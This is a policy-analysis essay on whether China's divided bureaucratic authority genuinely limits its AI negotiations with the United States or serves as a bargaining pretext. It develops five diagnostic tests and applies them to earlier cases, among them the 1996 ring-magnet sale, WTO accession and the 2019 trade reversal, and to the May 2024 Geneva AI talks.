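If the constraint is real, China's leader would accept anything up to 8, but the ministries whose cooperation he needs would accept no more than 4. If it is a pretext, the leader's own limit is 4. The ministries would follow him to 6 or beyond, but he tells his negotiators to blame them. Either way, the Americans hear that Beijing would like to agree to 6 but the ministries won't go above 4. Both versions end in a deal at 4, so Washington learns almost nothing from the deal about whether the constraint is real.

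Washington could then add something to its offer that the leader values enough to raise his limit by 2. If the constraint was a pretext, his limit rises from 4 to 6, he takes the deal, and the ministries' objections disappear. If the constraint is real, his limit rises from 8 to 10 but the ministries' limit stays at 4, so they still block the deal.

The offer might also appeal to the ministries. If it included chips that the companies they support badly want, their limit might rise to 6 too, and a real constraint would disappear as quickly as a false one. Putnam advises valuing a concession by how much it helps win the missing consent. The cleanest test would instead be an offer that pleases the leader and does little for anyone else. Even then, a leader who now wants the deal more might overrule his ministries, and a leader who is stalling would turn down the better offer because he expects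 to gain more by waiting. A failed offer is therefore consistent with both a real constraint and a stalling tactic. An offer that succeeds immediately, without an order from above or any benefit to the ministries, would be fairly good evidence of a pretext.

An order from the leader would be more informative. Suppose he would accept 8 and tells the ministries to accept 6. If they obey, the limit was real but he could remove it. If they still keep the deal near 4, even he cannot remove it. A leader using a pretext would not sincerely give the order, because he does not want 6. But a leader facing a real limit might not give it either, because he is busy or because overruling the ministries would do him too much political damage, so the lack of an order is hard to interpret.

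Finally, suppose China signs at 6 and a year later has delivered only 4. If the constraint is real, some agencies should have complied more than others. The internet regulator might have written its rule while a security ministry still refuses to share its testing methods, and the leader's office might have repeated the instruction or replaced someone. If the leader signed only to have something to announce at a summit, the missing parts would be the ones he never wanted, and he would not have disciplined anyone over them. The overall shortfall would look the same from abroad in both cases, so outsiders would need to know how the leader reacted, which Beijing seldom publishes.

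### Five tests

These differences lead to five tests. The table compares what each reading predicts, and also covers the view that Xi deliberately keeps authority divided for domestic reasons.

| Test | Real constraint | Tactic | Divided by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the limits vary with Beijing's interest while its institutions stay the same? | Not much | Yes | Only when Xi steps in |
| Does an order from the leader remove them? | Partly or slowly | Yes, quickly | Yes, but he rarely gives one |
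| Does the same delay appear in domestic policy? | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Do agencies fail to carry out what leaders promised? | Yes, against the leader's wishes | Only where the leader never meant it | Yes, when Xi's attention moves on |
| Does Beijing repair the problem when repair is cheap? | Yes | No | Not if it would weaken his control |

**Variation with interest.** If Chinese negotiators can commit on subjects Beijing likes, but other ministries always object on subjects it dislikes, Beijing's interests probably explain the difference better than its institutions. China's ministries and commissions change slowly, and Putnam objects to explaining foreign policy by the strength of a state's institutions because they vary so little from issue to issue or year to year. The comparison is fair only between promises that need consent from roughly the same bodies, so military AI declarations,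 for example, should mainly be compared with one another. Xi is more likely to spend time on subjects he cares about, so some variation would occur even if negotiators lacked authority by default.

Political scientists have long argued about how far officials can bind the leaders they serve. Malis and Thrall (2025) describe one camp that thinks a like-minded foreign-policy establishment keeps policy within narrow limits whoever is in charge, and another that emphasises the chief executive's own power. For China, it would help to see how quickly an obstacle disappears after Xi orders its removal. If one that had lasted for two years disappeared within days, he could presumably have removed it earlier, though he might have left it there out of neglect. If it survived a clear and sincere order, the tactical reading would be much harder to defend. The 2026 dialogue is the obvious place to apply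 this test, because the two leaders set it up themselves.

Domestic delay, like the long dispute over the Three Gorges dam, is good evidence of a real constraint because there is no foreign negotiator to fool. If the agencies involved in the negotiations also take years over domestic AI rules that the leadership wants, a bargaining tactic isn't needed to explain slow negotiations. Quick domestic rules would be evidence against a real constraint only if they needed the consent of the same bodies as the proposed agreement. A CAC rule on chatbots, for example, does not involve the army. Even proof that divided authority delays domestic decisions would not show that it had blocked a particular agreement, because the government might also not have wanted that agreement.

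One test is whether agencies fail to keep promises their leader has made. It requires a promise precise enough to break, and the leaders' AI statements have hardly included any so far. Partial delivery is particularly hard to judge, a problem that Andrew Mertha and Robert Pahre have modelled for Chinese promises on intellectual property. A broken promise most strongly suggests a real constraint when the leader clearly loses something from the failure and tries to correct it.

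**Easy fixes.** Beijing could give one official a written mandate, name a contact in each agency or send someone who tests AI models to the talks. If a real constraint were blocking an agreement that Xi wanted, he should welcome such changes, as Moravcsik's argument would suggest. But even simple changes can be politically difficult. A single head of AI policy, for example, would gain power over areas that Xi has divided between senior colleagues. This test is therefore fairest with small changes that don't affect the balance among those colleagues, such as letting a technical official from the CAC answer questions. Beijing's choice of a lead for the 2026 dialogue is harder to judge, because it could affect that balance.

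### How much one observation is worth

An observation helps distinguish a real constraint from a pretext only if it is more likely under one than under the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the constraint is real after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the constraint is real divided by its probability if the constraint is a pretext.

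If China sends generalist diplomats who cannot commit anyone, that is probably only weak evidence that the constraint is real, because China may be nearly as likely to send them as a tactic. Suppose the probability of such a delegation is 0.6 if the constraint is real and 0.5 if it is a tactic. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so someone who starts at even odds would raise their belief that the constraint is real from 50% to only about 55%.

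Now suppose the same agencies spend years deadlocked over a domestic AI rule that Xi had publicly asked for. If the probability of that is 0.6 under the constraint reading and 0.2 under the tactical reading, the ratio is 3, and belief in the constraint reading rises from 50% to 75%. About six independent observations like the weak delegation would have the same effect, since 1.2⁶ is roughly 3. But most evidence about the AI talks isn't independent. Several American officials' accounts of the same meeting should count for much less than reports of several different meetings.

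The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who gave the constraint reading only a 20% chance would move to about 43% after the domestic deadlock. Two analysts could therefore agree on how strongly the deadlock supported the constraint reading and still disagree about which reading was more likely.

### What "divided by design" would pass and fail

The domestic deadlock could not show whether the constraint is unwanted or Xi keeps it on purpose. Suppose the constraint reading, the tactical reading and the design position each start with a one-third chance, and the deadlock has a probability of 0.6 under both the constraint reading and the design position. The tactical reading then falls to about 14%, while the other two rise to about 43% each.

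If Xi divides authority to keep his subordinates in check, the division should also slow domestic policy, and he should be able to suspend it by order. The design position would therefore pass the tests on domestic delay and the leader's order. Xi would probably grant authority for a single meeting or promise, then take it back. Some agencies might neglect their promises once his attention moved elsewhere, but that would also happen under an ordinary constraint.

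The design position would do badly on the first test if the limits closely followed what Beijing wanted from Washington, even on matters Xi had left to others, because a division meant to manage rivals at home should not disappear whenever a foreign offer improves. The position would also fail if Beijing readily created one permanent office with power over the internet regulator, the planning agency and the security ministries. Such an office would suit a leader stuck with a constraint he disliked, but it would defeat the purpose of dividing authority.

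The best test for separating the design position from an ordinary constraint is whether Xi leaves authority divided even when the problem would be easy to fix. To separate the design position from a tactic, it is better to check whether divided authority also delays domestic decisions. The weaker version of the position, in which Xi inherited the problem and left it alone, is harder to rule out because he might fix it once it caused enough trouble. Xi may also have noticed that an arrangement he keeps for domestic reasons makes it easier to refuse foreign requests. If he now keeps it partly for that reason, his behaviour would look nearly the same under the design position and the tactical reading, and only a record of what he told his own officials could settle how much each motive mattered.

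## Earlier negotiations in which Chinese authority was divided

The five tests are easier to apply to older negotiations, because some participants have since given interviews and later events showed which promises China kept. The most useful cases come from the 1990s, when Chinese officials made promises about nuclear exports, pirated goods and trade barriers, but companies, local governments and other ministries would have to carry them out. Two later cases, from 2015 and 2019, took place under Xi.

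### Ring magnets for Pakistan, 1995–96

Between December 1994 and mid-1995, a Chinese state company shipped about 5,000 ring magnets to a Pakistani laboratory that enriched uranium. The magnets fit the top bearings of gas centrifuges. The sale apparently broke the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China had joined in 1992, because the laboratory was not under international safeguards. Kan (2006), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, identifies the seller as the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that China's cabinet directly controlled the corporation's parent company.

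The Washington Times revealed the sale in February 1996, and the Foreign Ministry had to explain it. US law required sanctions if the Chinese government had "willfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, so the talks were largely about who in Beijing had known. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, draws on interviews with officials from both sides and finds that the Chinese negotiators never formally admitted the sale. They argued that ring magnets were not on the international list of controlled nuclear goods. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*, they also said that any such deal would have been routine and of little interest to top officials.

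The leaders may really not have known, since the magnets cost only about $70,000 in total and similar ones go into stereos and windscreen wipers. But the CIA director, John Deutch, reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and the defence secretary agreed. The Commerce and Treasury departments and the US Trade Representative's office, which all had an interest in promoting trade with China, replied that there was no solid proof. Boeing and Westinghouse had also warned the White House that sanctions would hurt their business in China. On 10 May 1996 the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions, because it had no evidence that China's government had willfully helped.

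This decision is weak evidence that the leaders didn't know about the transfer. Washington had good reasons to accept their explanation whether or not it was true, and to reach the decision, American officials only had to conclude that they could not prove intent. Iran Watch's *House International Relations Committee Hearing* includes the opposite claim, made that June, that Chinese officials had known about the transfer and arranged it. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the leaders knew.

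China avoided sanctions by pledging not to help any nuclear facility that lacked international safeguards. It told the Americans privately that this covered ring magnets, but refused to say so in public. That autumn, a leaked CIA report said the same company had sold a special furnace and diagnostic equipment to Pakistani facilities without safeguards, and that the sale had probably needed senior approval. American officials did not say publicly whether the sale came before or after the pledge.

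In 1997 US officials said China was keeping its pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord*. The American official Robert Einhorn said Washington knew of no shipments to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear programme since May 1996, in a statement reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Einhorn on PRC Nonproliferation* (2015). But Kan cites later US government reports of continuing contacts between Chinese companies and that programme.

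The best evidence of a real constraint is that Beijing strengthened its own export controls. Medeiros reports that the central government had lost much of its control over the nuclear industry just as companies gained more reason to export. Chinese officials recognised that their unpublished rules on nuclear exports were too weak to make companies keep the government's promises. Medeiros's main sources for this were in the Foreign Ministry and had some interest in blaming the companies. But China did issue nuclear export regulations in September 1997, sixteen months after the pledge, and extended them in June 1998 to goods with both civilian and military uses. In 1997 the Foreign Ministry also set up the arms control department that now coordinates its work on AI.

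A government that blames weak control at home also gives the other side a reason to demand stronger control. Beijing said it had neither ordered nor approved the sale, according to *Export Controls in the People's Republic of China 1998* (Cupitt and Murayama 1999). This denial helped the Americans argue that China needed effective export controls before civilian nuclear trade could begin under a dormant 1985 agreement. China had an incentive to meet this demand because its nuclear industry wanted American reactor technology. The new rules therefore show that Beijing could repair the problem, but not that it would have done so without that incentive.

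China handled missile exports differently. In November 2000 it promised to publish controls on them "as soon as possible", but it did so only in August 2002, two months before a summit between Presidents Jiang Zemin and George W. Bush. Kan cites press reports that China had warned in July 2000 that it would continue its missile exports if Washington provided missile defences to Taiwan. Such a threat makes sense only if Beijing could largely control the exports. The comparison with nuclear goods is inexact because different companies sold the missiles. But Beijing seems to have used its control over missile exports as a bargaining tool, which supports the tactical reading. The magnet case is better evidence for a real constraint that Beijing could reduce when it had a reason to.

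### Promises that both sides expect China to keep only in part

In the same month as the ring magnets decision, the Clinton administration was threatening sanctions over pirated American software, music and films. China had signed agreements on intellectual property in 1992 and 1995, and the Americans complained that it had not carried out the second. Mertha and Pahre (2005), in *Patently Misleading*, model this kind of negotiation, assuming that both governments know before they sign that China will carry out only part of the agreement.

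Trade officials from the central government sign the agreement, but the work of carrying it out falls mostly to local copyright offices, market regulators and police, who depend on local governments for money and staff. A city that gets jobs and taxes from a pirate factory has little reason to close it. Both negotiating teams know this, so they can estimate how much enforcement a given text would produce and bargain accordingly.

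An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the bargaining. On a scale from 0 (no enforcement) to 10 (full enforcement), local officials would choose 2 if left alone. Both governments expect them to move halfway from 2 towards whatever the agreement requires. An agreement at 6 would produce enforcement at 4, and an agreement at 10 would produce enforcement at 6. If Washington wants enforcement at 6, it should ask for an agreement at 10. Chinese leaders who are content with 6 can sign that agreement, and neither side deceives the other, because both expect China to deliver 6.

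Mertha and Pahre find that the results differ significantly from those of ratification theories such as Putnam's. In a ratification model, the local officials could block the agreement, so their reluctance would protect Beijing from larger demands. In the invented example, the officials cannot stop Beijing from signing, and their reluctance leads Washington to demand more on paper. Weak control at home is then much less useful to Chinese negotiators as a bargaining tool.

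A broken promise also becomes harder to judge. Suppose China's leaders secretly want enforcement at only 4. They could sign the same agreement at 10 and let local officials move only a quarter of the way towards it, which would produce 4. Because both sides had expected 6, only the gap between 6 and 4 is evidence of bad faith, not the whole gap between 10 and 4. Even the smaller gap might mean only that both sides had underestimated local resistance. An outsider who knows only the text of the agreement cannot tell how much of the shortfall the negotiators had expected. If American negotiators think Chinese agencies would carry out only half of a promise to test AI models, they too might ask for more than they expect to get.

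As the sanctions deadline in the piracy dispute approached in June 1996, China closed fifteen factories that were making pirated discs, and the two governments reached a new agreement. The central government could evidently shut particular factories when it cared enough. But piracy remained widespread for years afterwards, and regular inspections across a large country need far more local cooperation than a few closures. Divided authority was therefore more plausibly a real constraint on everyday enforcement than on closing large, well-known factories.

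### Accession to the World Trade Organization, 1999

China applied to join the world trading system in 1986 and was still negotiating in 1999. Membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) would bring foreign competition to industries that government ministries had protected. *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith, 1999) describes how these ministries resisted American demands in the mid-1990s with the support of the premier, Li Peng. China's offers therefore stayed well short of what Washington would accept. Global Policy Forum lists the security services, the military, steel companies and the ministry in charge of telecommunications among the opponents. The trade ministries supported membership, as did officials from Shanghai and Guangdong, which expected to benefit from it.

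The leadership's position changed before the ministries' did. Zhu Rongji replaced Li as premier in March 1998 and at first cared less about the WTO than President Jiang did. But Zhu was trying to reform China's state companies, and when they resisted, he came to see foreign competition as a way to force them to change. This fits Moravcsik's expectation that leaders use international agreements to weaken opponents at home. The resistance to Zhu's reforms also shows that the ministries and state companies were obstructing purely domestic policy.

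As of June 1998, China had made no offer that the Americans considered viable. President Bill Clinton wrote to Jiang three times between November 1998 and February 1999 to urge a deal. Later that February, an enlarged Politburo meeting apparently approved broad concessions. The ministries had a chance to object, but Jiang's support for membership was obvious and some of them kept quiet. By April 1999 Zhu could take a far-reaching offer to Washington, although the same ministries still had a great deal to lose.

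Clinton then turned down the offer because his domestic advisers feared Congress would reject the deal. Shortly afterwards, the US Trade Representative's office published a seventeen-page list of China's concessions, and Chinese ministries that had kept quiet began to complain. Wu Jichuan, the minister in charge of telecommunications, reportedly offered to resign. The Heritage Foundation's *Information Ministry Chief's Resignation is a Letter to Bill Clinton* (1999) cites a Wall Street Journal report that he had asked for a transfer to a provincial post. In May, during NATO's war against Serbia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, apparently by accident, and angry students called Zhu a traitor. Jiang told an internal meeting that China had waited thirteen years to join and could wait thirteen more.

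Some Chinese statements from these months sound like attempts to use domestic opposition as a bargaining tactic. State Councillor Wu Yi, who had helped negotiate the deal, told reporters that the government would consult large companies such as China Telecom. She said China could give up the idea if people thought the Americans were demanding too much. In September the trade minister told the Americans that China had offered to let foreigners own 49% of telecommunications service companies, not the 51% on the published list. Beijing may well have used the public anger to try to win back some concessions.

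Fewsmith thinks the delay reflected more than hard bargaining, and Zhu's treatment supports this. He lost responsibility for reforming state companies and reportedly offered to resign several times. Leaders who were only staging a dispute for the Americans are unlikely to have let it damage their own premier so much. Jiang seems to have regained full control only in September, and the two countries signed an agreement on 15 November after six days of talks. The agreement was roughly as strong as the April offer, but the opponents won a small concession on telecommunications, where foreigners could own at most half of any service company.

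Accession is fairly good evidence for the narrower constraint reading. The ministries delayed an agreement for years, and top leaders overrode them within months of taking up the matter. But the leaders' order had to survive a public failure and an international crisis, and Jiang had to spend months rebuilding support for it. There is little sign that Jiang kept the ministries divided on purpose, since their resistance weakened a policy he had publicly supported.

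This account depends heavily on Fewsmith's anonymous interviews from the summer and autumn of 1999. Several people interviewed in June said that some ministries had played no part in preparing China's offer, but people interviewed in October contradicted this. If the first group was right, the leaders bypassed some opponents instead of overruling them. Either way, the ministries could not stop the top leaders from making the offer.

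### A quick delegation in 2015 and a reversal in 2019

Xi's government showed in 2015 how quickly it could bring agencies together. At the end of August, American newspapers reported that President Barack Obama's administration was preparing sanctions over the theft of trade secrets by Chinese hackers. Xi was due in Washington less than a month later. On 9 September Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member who oversaw the police and the civilian intelligence services, arrived there as Xi's envoy with officials responsible for policing, state security, justice and the internet. Later that month, Xi and Obama announced that neither government would knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its companies.

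Beijing put together a delegation from several security bodies in less than two weeks, which suggests that divided authority does not always prevent China from sending the right people. But most of those bodies already answered to Meng, though he had no authority over the army's hackers. No civilian official below Xi has similar authority over all the bodies that govern AI. The threat of sanctions just before a state visit also gave Xi a strong reason to act.

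The trade talks of 2019 are much harder to interpret. Vice Premier Liu He had spent months negotiating a draft agreement of about 150 pages with the Trump administration. In early May, China sent back a version that removed many of its commitments, including promises to write reforms into Chinese law. Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative, accused Beijing of going back on what it had agreed. Liu replied that the two sides had not finished agreeing on the text. On 10 May Trump raised the tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10% to 25%.

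One explanation is that leaders in Beijing vetoed concessions Liu had negotiated. The promised legal changes would have affected many ministries and state companies, and other leaders may have seen the complete text only late in the talks. Press reports at the time said that Xi had rejected some of the concessions after consulting senior colleagues. If so, Liu lacked the authority to finish the deal. But the limit came from the leadership, so the episode would not show that ministries can block an agreement Xi wants.

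The reversal could also have been a tactic. Trump had been speaking optimistically about a deal and pressing the US central bank to cut interest rates. Chinese leaders may have taken this as a sign that the American economy was weak and that Trump would accept less. The late change to the text would then have been an attempt to get better terms, whether or not officials in Beijing disagreed with each other.

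A third possible explanation for a reversal late in the 2018–2019 trade talks is that more precise text exposed disagreements, which would require neither a veto nor a bargaining tactic. *The U.S.-China Trade Negotiation* (Zhang 2020) criticises the usual two-level view of trade talks for its focus on politics, and studies these negotiations using the economics of contracts. Trade agreements are incomplete partly because detailed terms take a lot of work to write and enforce, and partly because nobody can foresee everything that may happen. Two governments can easily agree to protect trade secrets, but they are more likely to discover disagreements when someone drafts the exact change to a law and the penalty for not making it.

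In January 2020 the two governments signed a "phase one" deal that included promises on intellectual property and technology transfer. China might have accepted these because Xi had by then overcome opposition at home, or because a bargaining tactic had failed and led to higher tariffs. The reversal is about as likely if divided authority was a real constraint as if it was a tactic, so it gives little reason to favor either explanation.

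### How well the tests work

The most informative test was whether an order from the leader removed the obstacle. It worked well for the WTO negotiations because Fewsmith could roughly reconstruct when the leaders decided and how the ministries behaved before and after. The test is of little use for the 2019 reversal because outsiders don't know what Xi told Liu to offer or when Xi saw the text. Most of the AI talks are closer to the 2019 case in this respect.

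It was also useful to check for similar delays in domestic policy. State companies resisted Zhu's domestic reforms as well as the WTO deal. The central government also seems to have lost control of the nuclear industry for reasons unrelated to any negotiation, but this is weaker evidence because it comes largely from what Foreign Ministry officials told Medeiros.

China improved its nuclear export controls after Washington had threatened sanctions and offered nuclear trade. The improvement does not by itself show that the earlier weakness reflected a real constraint, because a government using weak controls as a pretext might also have fixed them once the incentives were large enough. A repair made before anyone offered Beijing a reward would be more convincing evidence.

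Broken promises were the least useful evidence of whether divided authority was a real constraint or a tactic. The piracy agreements show that both sides can expect from the start that promises won't be fully kept, and the contacts with Pakistan show how hard it is to find out whether a promise has been broken. Comparing subjects on which Beijing's interests differ worked somewhat better, but nuclear and missile exports also involved different companies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of Beijing's interests.

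In none of these cases has divided authority been proven to be a pretext. That may be because Beijing rarely uses this pretext, or because a successful one would look like a real constraint and the Chinese officials who could expose it have little reason to do so. The ring magnet sale could still turn out to be such a case if documents showed that senior leaders had approved it.

Five cases are also too few to show how often either reading is right, and they are not independent. Three took place between 1995 and 1999, when Jiang led the Party, and some people appear in more than one case. The two cases from Xi's time have the least evidence about decisions inside the government. American officials and scholars wrote most of the accounts available in English, and many of them took part in the disputes or interviewed people who did.

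These cases are famous mainly because each became a crisis or led to a major agreement, and so attracted the attention of top leaders. That probably makes overcoming divided authority look easier for a Chinese leader than it usually is. If a modest proposal failed because two ministries could not agree and nobody took the dispute to the Politburo, it would not have led to a summit or a threat of sanctions, and probably nobody would have written a book about it. Such failures could be common, and would be the best examples of a real constraint.

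## The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They met for seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Biden and Xi had called for the talks six months earlier at their summit in Woodside, near San Francisco. The negotiations of the 1990s were about promises, but the Americans did not ask for any in Geneva. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) reports that officials wanted only an "exchange of views", with no joint statement. Several analysts nevertheless cite the meeting as a case of China sending the wrong people.

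### What each government published

The White House and China's Foreign Ministry each published a short readout of the talks. The ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs posted the Chinese readout on its WeChat blog, and Geopolitechs translated it. The two readouts list the same agencies but describe the conversation rather differently.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
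|---|---|---|
| American leads | Tarun Chhabra (National Security Council) and Seth Center (State Department) | The same |
| Chinese lead | Not named | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's North American department |
| Other Chinese bodies | Ministry of Science and Technology, NDRC, CAC, MIIT, office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission | The same |
| American agencies | White House, State, Commerce | The same |
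| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on AI |
| International rules | Keep building "global consensus" on safe AI | The United Nations should lead |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the leaders agreed in San Francisco |

Each government left out the other's complaint. The White House did not explain what it meant by "misuse". Geopolitechs, in *A few thoughts on the first Sino…*, guesses that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that American officials wanted voters to see them raise these issues in an election year. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, point out that the Americans also said nothing in public about the proposed role for the United Nations, which could sideline Washington.

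Neither government's readout mentions nuclear weapons, but The Japan Times reports that officials on both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war set off by a computer. Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Both readouts therefore omitted the subject on which the governments were closest to agreeing, so a topic's absence from a readout is poor evidence that nobody raised it.

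### Whether the agenda was military or civilian

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Geneva meeting focused on military applications of AI. American officials gave a different impression in their briefing before the talks. They said the goal was to discuss risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems, and compared the talks to civilian efforts such as Biden's executive order on AI and the G7's statement. They did not mention the American campaign for responsible military use of AI, which some 53 countries, but not China, had joined.

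The delegates also planned to discuss AI's roles in the military and national security, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). An American official complained that China's rapid use of AI in its civilian, military and security sectors often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The same official would not say whether nuclear weapons would have priority, according to a Reuters report that CNBC Africa published as *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

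The agenda was most likely mainly civilian, with military uses as one topic. Neither government listed a defence body among those attending. The attendees who later spoke to The Times remembered discussing runaway AI and export controls, which also suggests that the meeting wasn't mainly about weapons.

The PLA's absence from Geneva is less revealing than it first appears, because the PLA had its own channel to the Americans and the Pentagon seems to have stayed away too. At Woodside the two presidents had agreed to restore military contacts and to hold AI talks, and they treated these as separate matters. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* notes that the two countries' top generals spoke by phone in December 2023 and that lower-level military officials met in January 2024. The Chinese delegation in Geneva could not have promised anything about military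 AI, and the American delegation was no better equipped to discuss such a promise.

### The claim of a mismatch

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, gives the usual account of what went wrong, which is that Washington brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a "mismatch" and blame it for the talks' drift into politics and trade.

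The list of agencies rules out the simplest version of the claim. Four of the six Chinese bodies regulate, plan or fund AI at home, and the White House named them. The delegation also had a link to the Party leadership through the office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which is run by Wang Yi, the foreign minister. But with about nine seats for six bodies, most can have sent only one or two people, and neither government published their names or posts. The CAC's representative might have been someone who works on testing models or someone from an office that handles foreign visitors, and the Americans would have had very different conversations with each.

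The claim about the American side is also doubtful. Asia Society says that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva and that neither government had put institutions with it in charge. Chhabra and Center both worked on technology policy, but the National Security Council and the State Department do not test models. The Commerce Department housed both the new AI Safety Institute, which did test them, and the bureau that runs export controls. The readouts do not show which of the two sent someone. Singer and Asia Society can both be right only if "technical experts" means officials who knew the subject well, not people whose job is to evaluate models.

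Yang and his American counterparts, Chhabra and Center, were of similar rank. Yang headed a department, which put him below the Foreign Ministry's vice-ministers. Breaking Defense describes Chhabra and Center as mid-tier officials and adds that Center did not hold ambassadorial rank. None of the three could give orders to another agency at home. A Chinese vice-premier would have had more authority, but the American delegation had nobody of similar standing.

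The remaining complaint is about who led and who spoke. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, while Yang handled relations with the United States. Before the meeting, press reports had named the NDRC alongside the Foreign Ministry as China's representatives, which would fit the coordinating role that Sheehan describes, but Yang was the only Chinese co-chair. The readouts do not show how much of the seven hours he spent speaking, or whether the officials from the CAC and MIIT said anything useful.

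Participants have said more about what was discussed than about who took part. The Times interviewed four attendees but does not report any of them saying that Chinese technical officials stayed silent, lacked knowledge or had to ask Beijing for instructions. Rush Doshi's complaint about the foreign ministry is about who was sent, but it is second-hand.

The attendees' memories may also have shifted. According to The Times, the Americans arrived with high hopes that were "abruptly dashed", but days before the meeting, American officials had tried to lower expectations. They may have hoped for more in private than they admitted to reporters, or the lack of any follow-up may have made the meeting seem worse in hindsight.

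### Why the North American department led

China's arms control diplomats handle negotiations on global AI governance, so they were the obvious alternative to Yang's department. But the choice of Yang's department may simply have been routine. The talks came out of a meeting between the two presidents, and the department responsible for the United States would normally follow up on what they had agreed. The Chinese readout ends with both sides recommitting to the San Francisco consensus. Asia Society points out that the State Department did not put its own arms controllers in charge either.

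Geopolitechs argues that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of managing relations with Washington, much like talks on climate change, and that AI safety came second. It calls Geneva a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but one that had some value when relations were so tense. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar quoted by the South China Morning Post (2024), said China joins such talks to gain insight and influence and to show that it is a responsible power. Beijing could do both to some extent just by attending. This explanation is compatible with routine, because a ministry can follow its usual practice and also care more about the relationship than about AI.

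Choosing Yang, an America specialist, to lead the Chinese side hardly reduced its authority. The arms control department could not have promised much more, since it belongs to the same ministry and has no more power over the CAC or the PLA. Its officials presumably knew more about AI, so the choice may have left the meeting with less expertise. A supporter of the tactical reading might suspect that China chose Yang to avoid precise questions about testing models.

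Avoidance would be a more convincing explanation if Beijing usually put technical officials in charge when it wanted a result, but there is at least one counterexample. American officials said they had "negotiated very hard" with China over the text of a United Nations resolution on AI, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. Chinese diplomats were evidently able to settle the wording of an AI document two months before Geneva. The resolution was not binding, so it does not show that they could have committed the CAC to anything.

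Routine therefore best explains who chaired the meeting, and Beijing probably saw no reason to depart from it because it mainly wanted to manage relations with the United States. China might have sent a similar delegation if it had wanted to avoid commitments, but the choice of department is only weak evidence that it did.

### Export controls as an open disagreement

By May 2024 Washington had revised its rules on selling AI chips to China several times in eighteen months. Biden had also signed an order in August 2023 restricting American investment in Chinese AI. The controls seemed likely to grow. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, cites a Reuters report that Washington might extend them from chips to advanced AI models.

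The Chinese delegation tried to get these limits reversed, according to the website China-US Focus. Before leaving for Geneva, the Americans had told reporters that their technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". Singer says Washington also rejected "chips for safety", in which it would relax controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Each delegation therefore arrived unwilling to discuss the other's main concern on the other's terms.

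Experts outside government disagreed in a similar way. The Geopolitechs analysis gives a first-hand account of several discussions on AI governance in the months before Geneva. The American experts wanted to know whether China took seriously catastrophic risks such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI and about where American export controls would stop. Some of them thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to label AI-made content, check their training data and pass safety evaluations, while American companies had only made voluntary commitments. They had little confidence that Washington could regulate its own industry. Chinese officials who shared these doubts could have asked whether the American delegation was able to commit anyone.

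The protest over export controls shows that the two governments disagreed about substance, which alone could explain why Geneva achieved so little. It is weaker evidence about authority, because diplomats can complain without another ministry's consent, whether or not they have the power to make commitments. The protest would also have suited a government that wanted to avoid spending the day on AI risk. But China had objected to the controls openly, and long before Geneva. Chinese state media also objected openly. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* cites observers who blamed Washington's "obsession" with competing over AI.

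### The second round that never took place

*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy analyst at Georgetown University, as saying at the time that the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued. Neither government announced a date for another meeting, but Geopolitechs expected the two sides to meet again because both readouts were friendly in tone.

Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing in late August 2024. According to the Chinese account of their talks, the two sides intended to hold a video call between military commanders and, at a suitable time, a second round of talks on AI. The commanders held their call about two weeks later, but the second AI round did not take place.

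The call needed only the two militaries, while an AI round involved six Chinese bodies, and this difference could support the constraint reading. But Beijing had brought those six together within six months of Woodside, so it could presumably have done so again. By September the American presidential election was also approaching, and both governments had good reason to wait for the result. Sullivan had the impression that Chinese leaders saw AI cooperation as a longer-term process, which suggests that they were in no hurry.

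RSIS had warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, and that is roughly what happened. The new team showed little interest when Sullivan urged it to continue them, and it did not keep the State Department post that Center had held. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Interest returned only after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that was alarmingly good at breaking into computer systems. Within weeks, American officials were quietly exploring a new channel.

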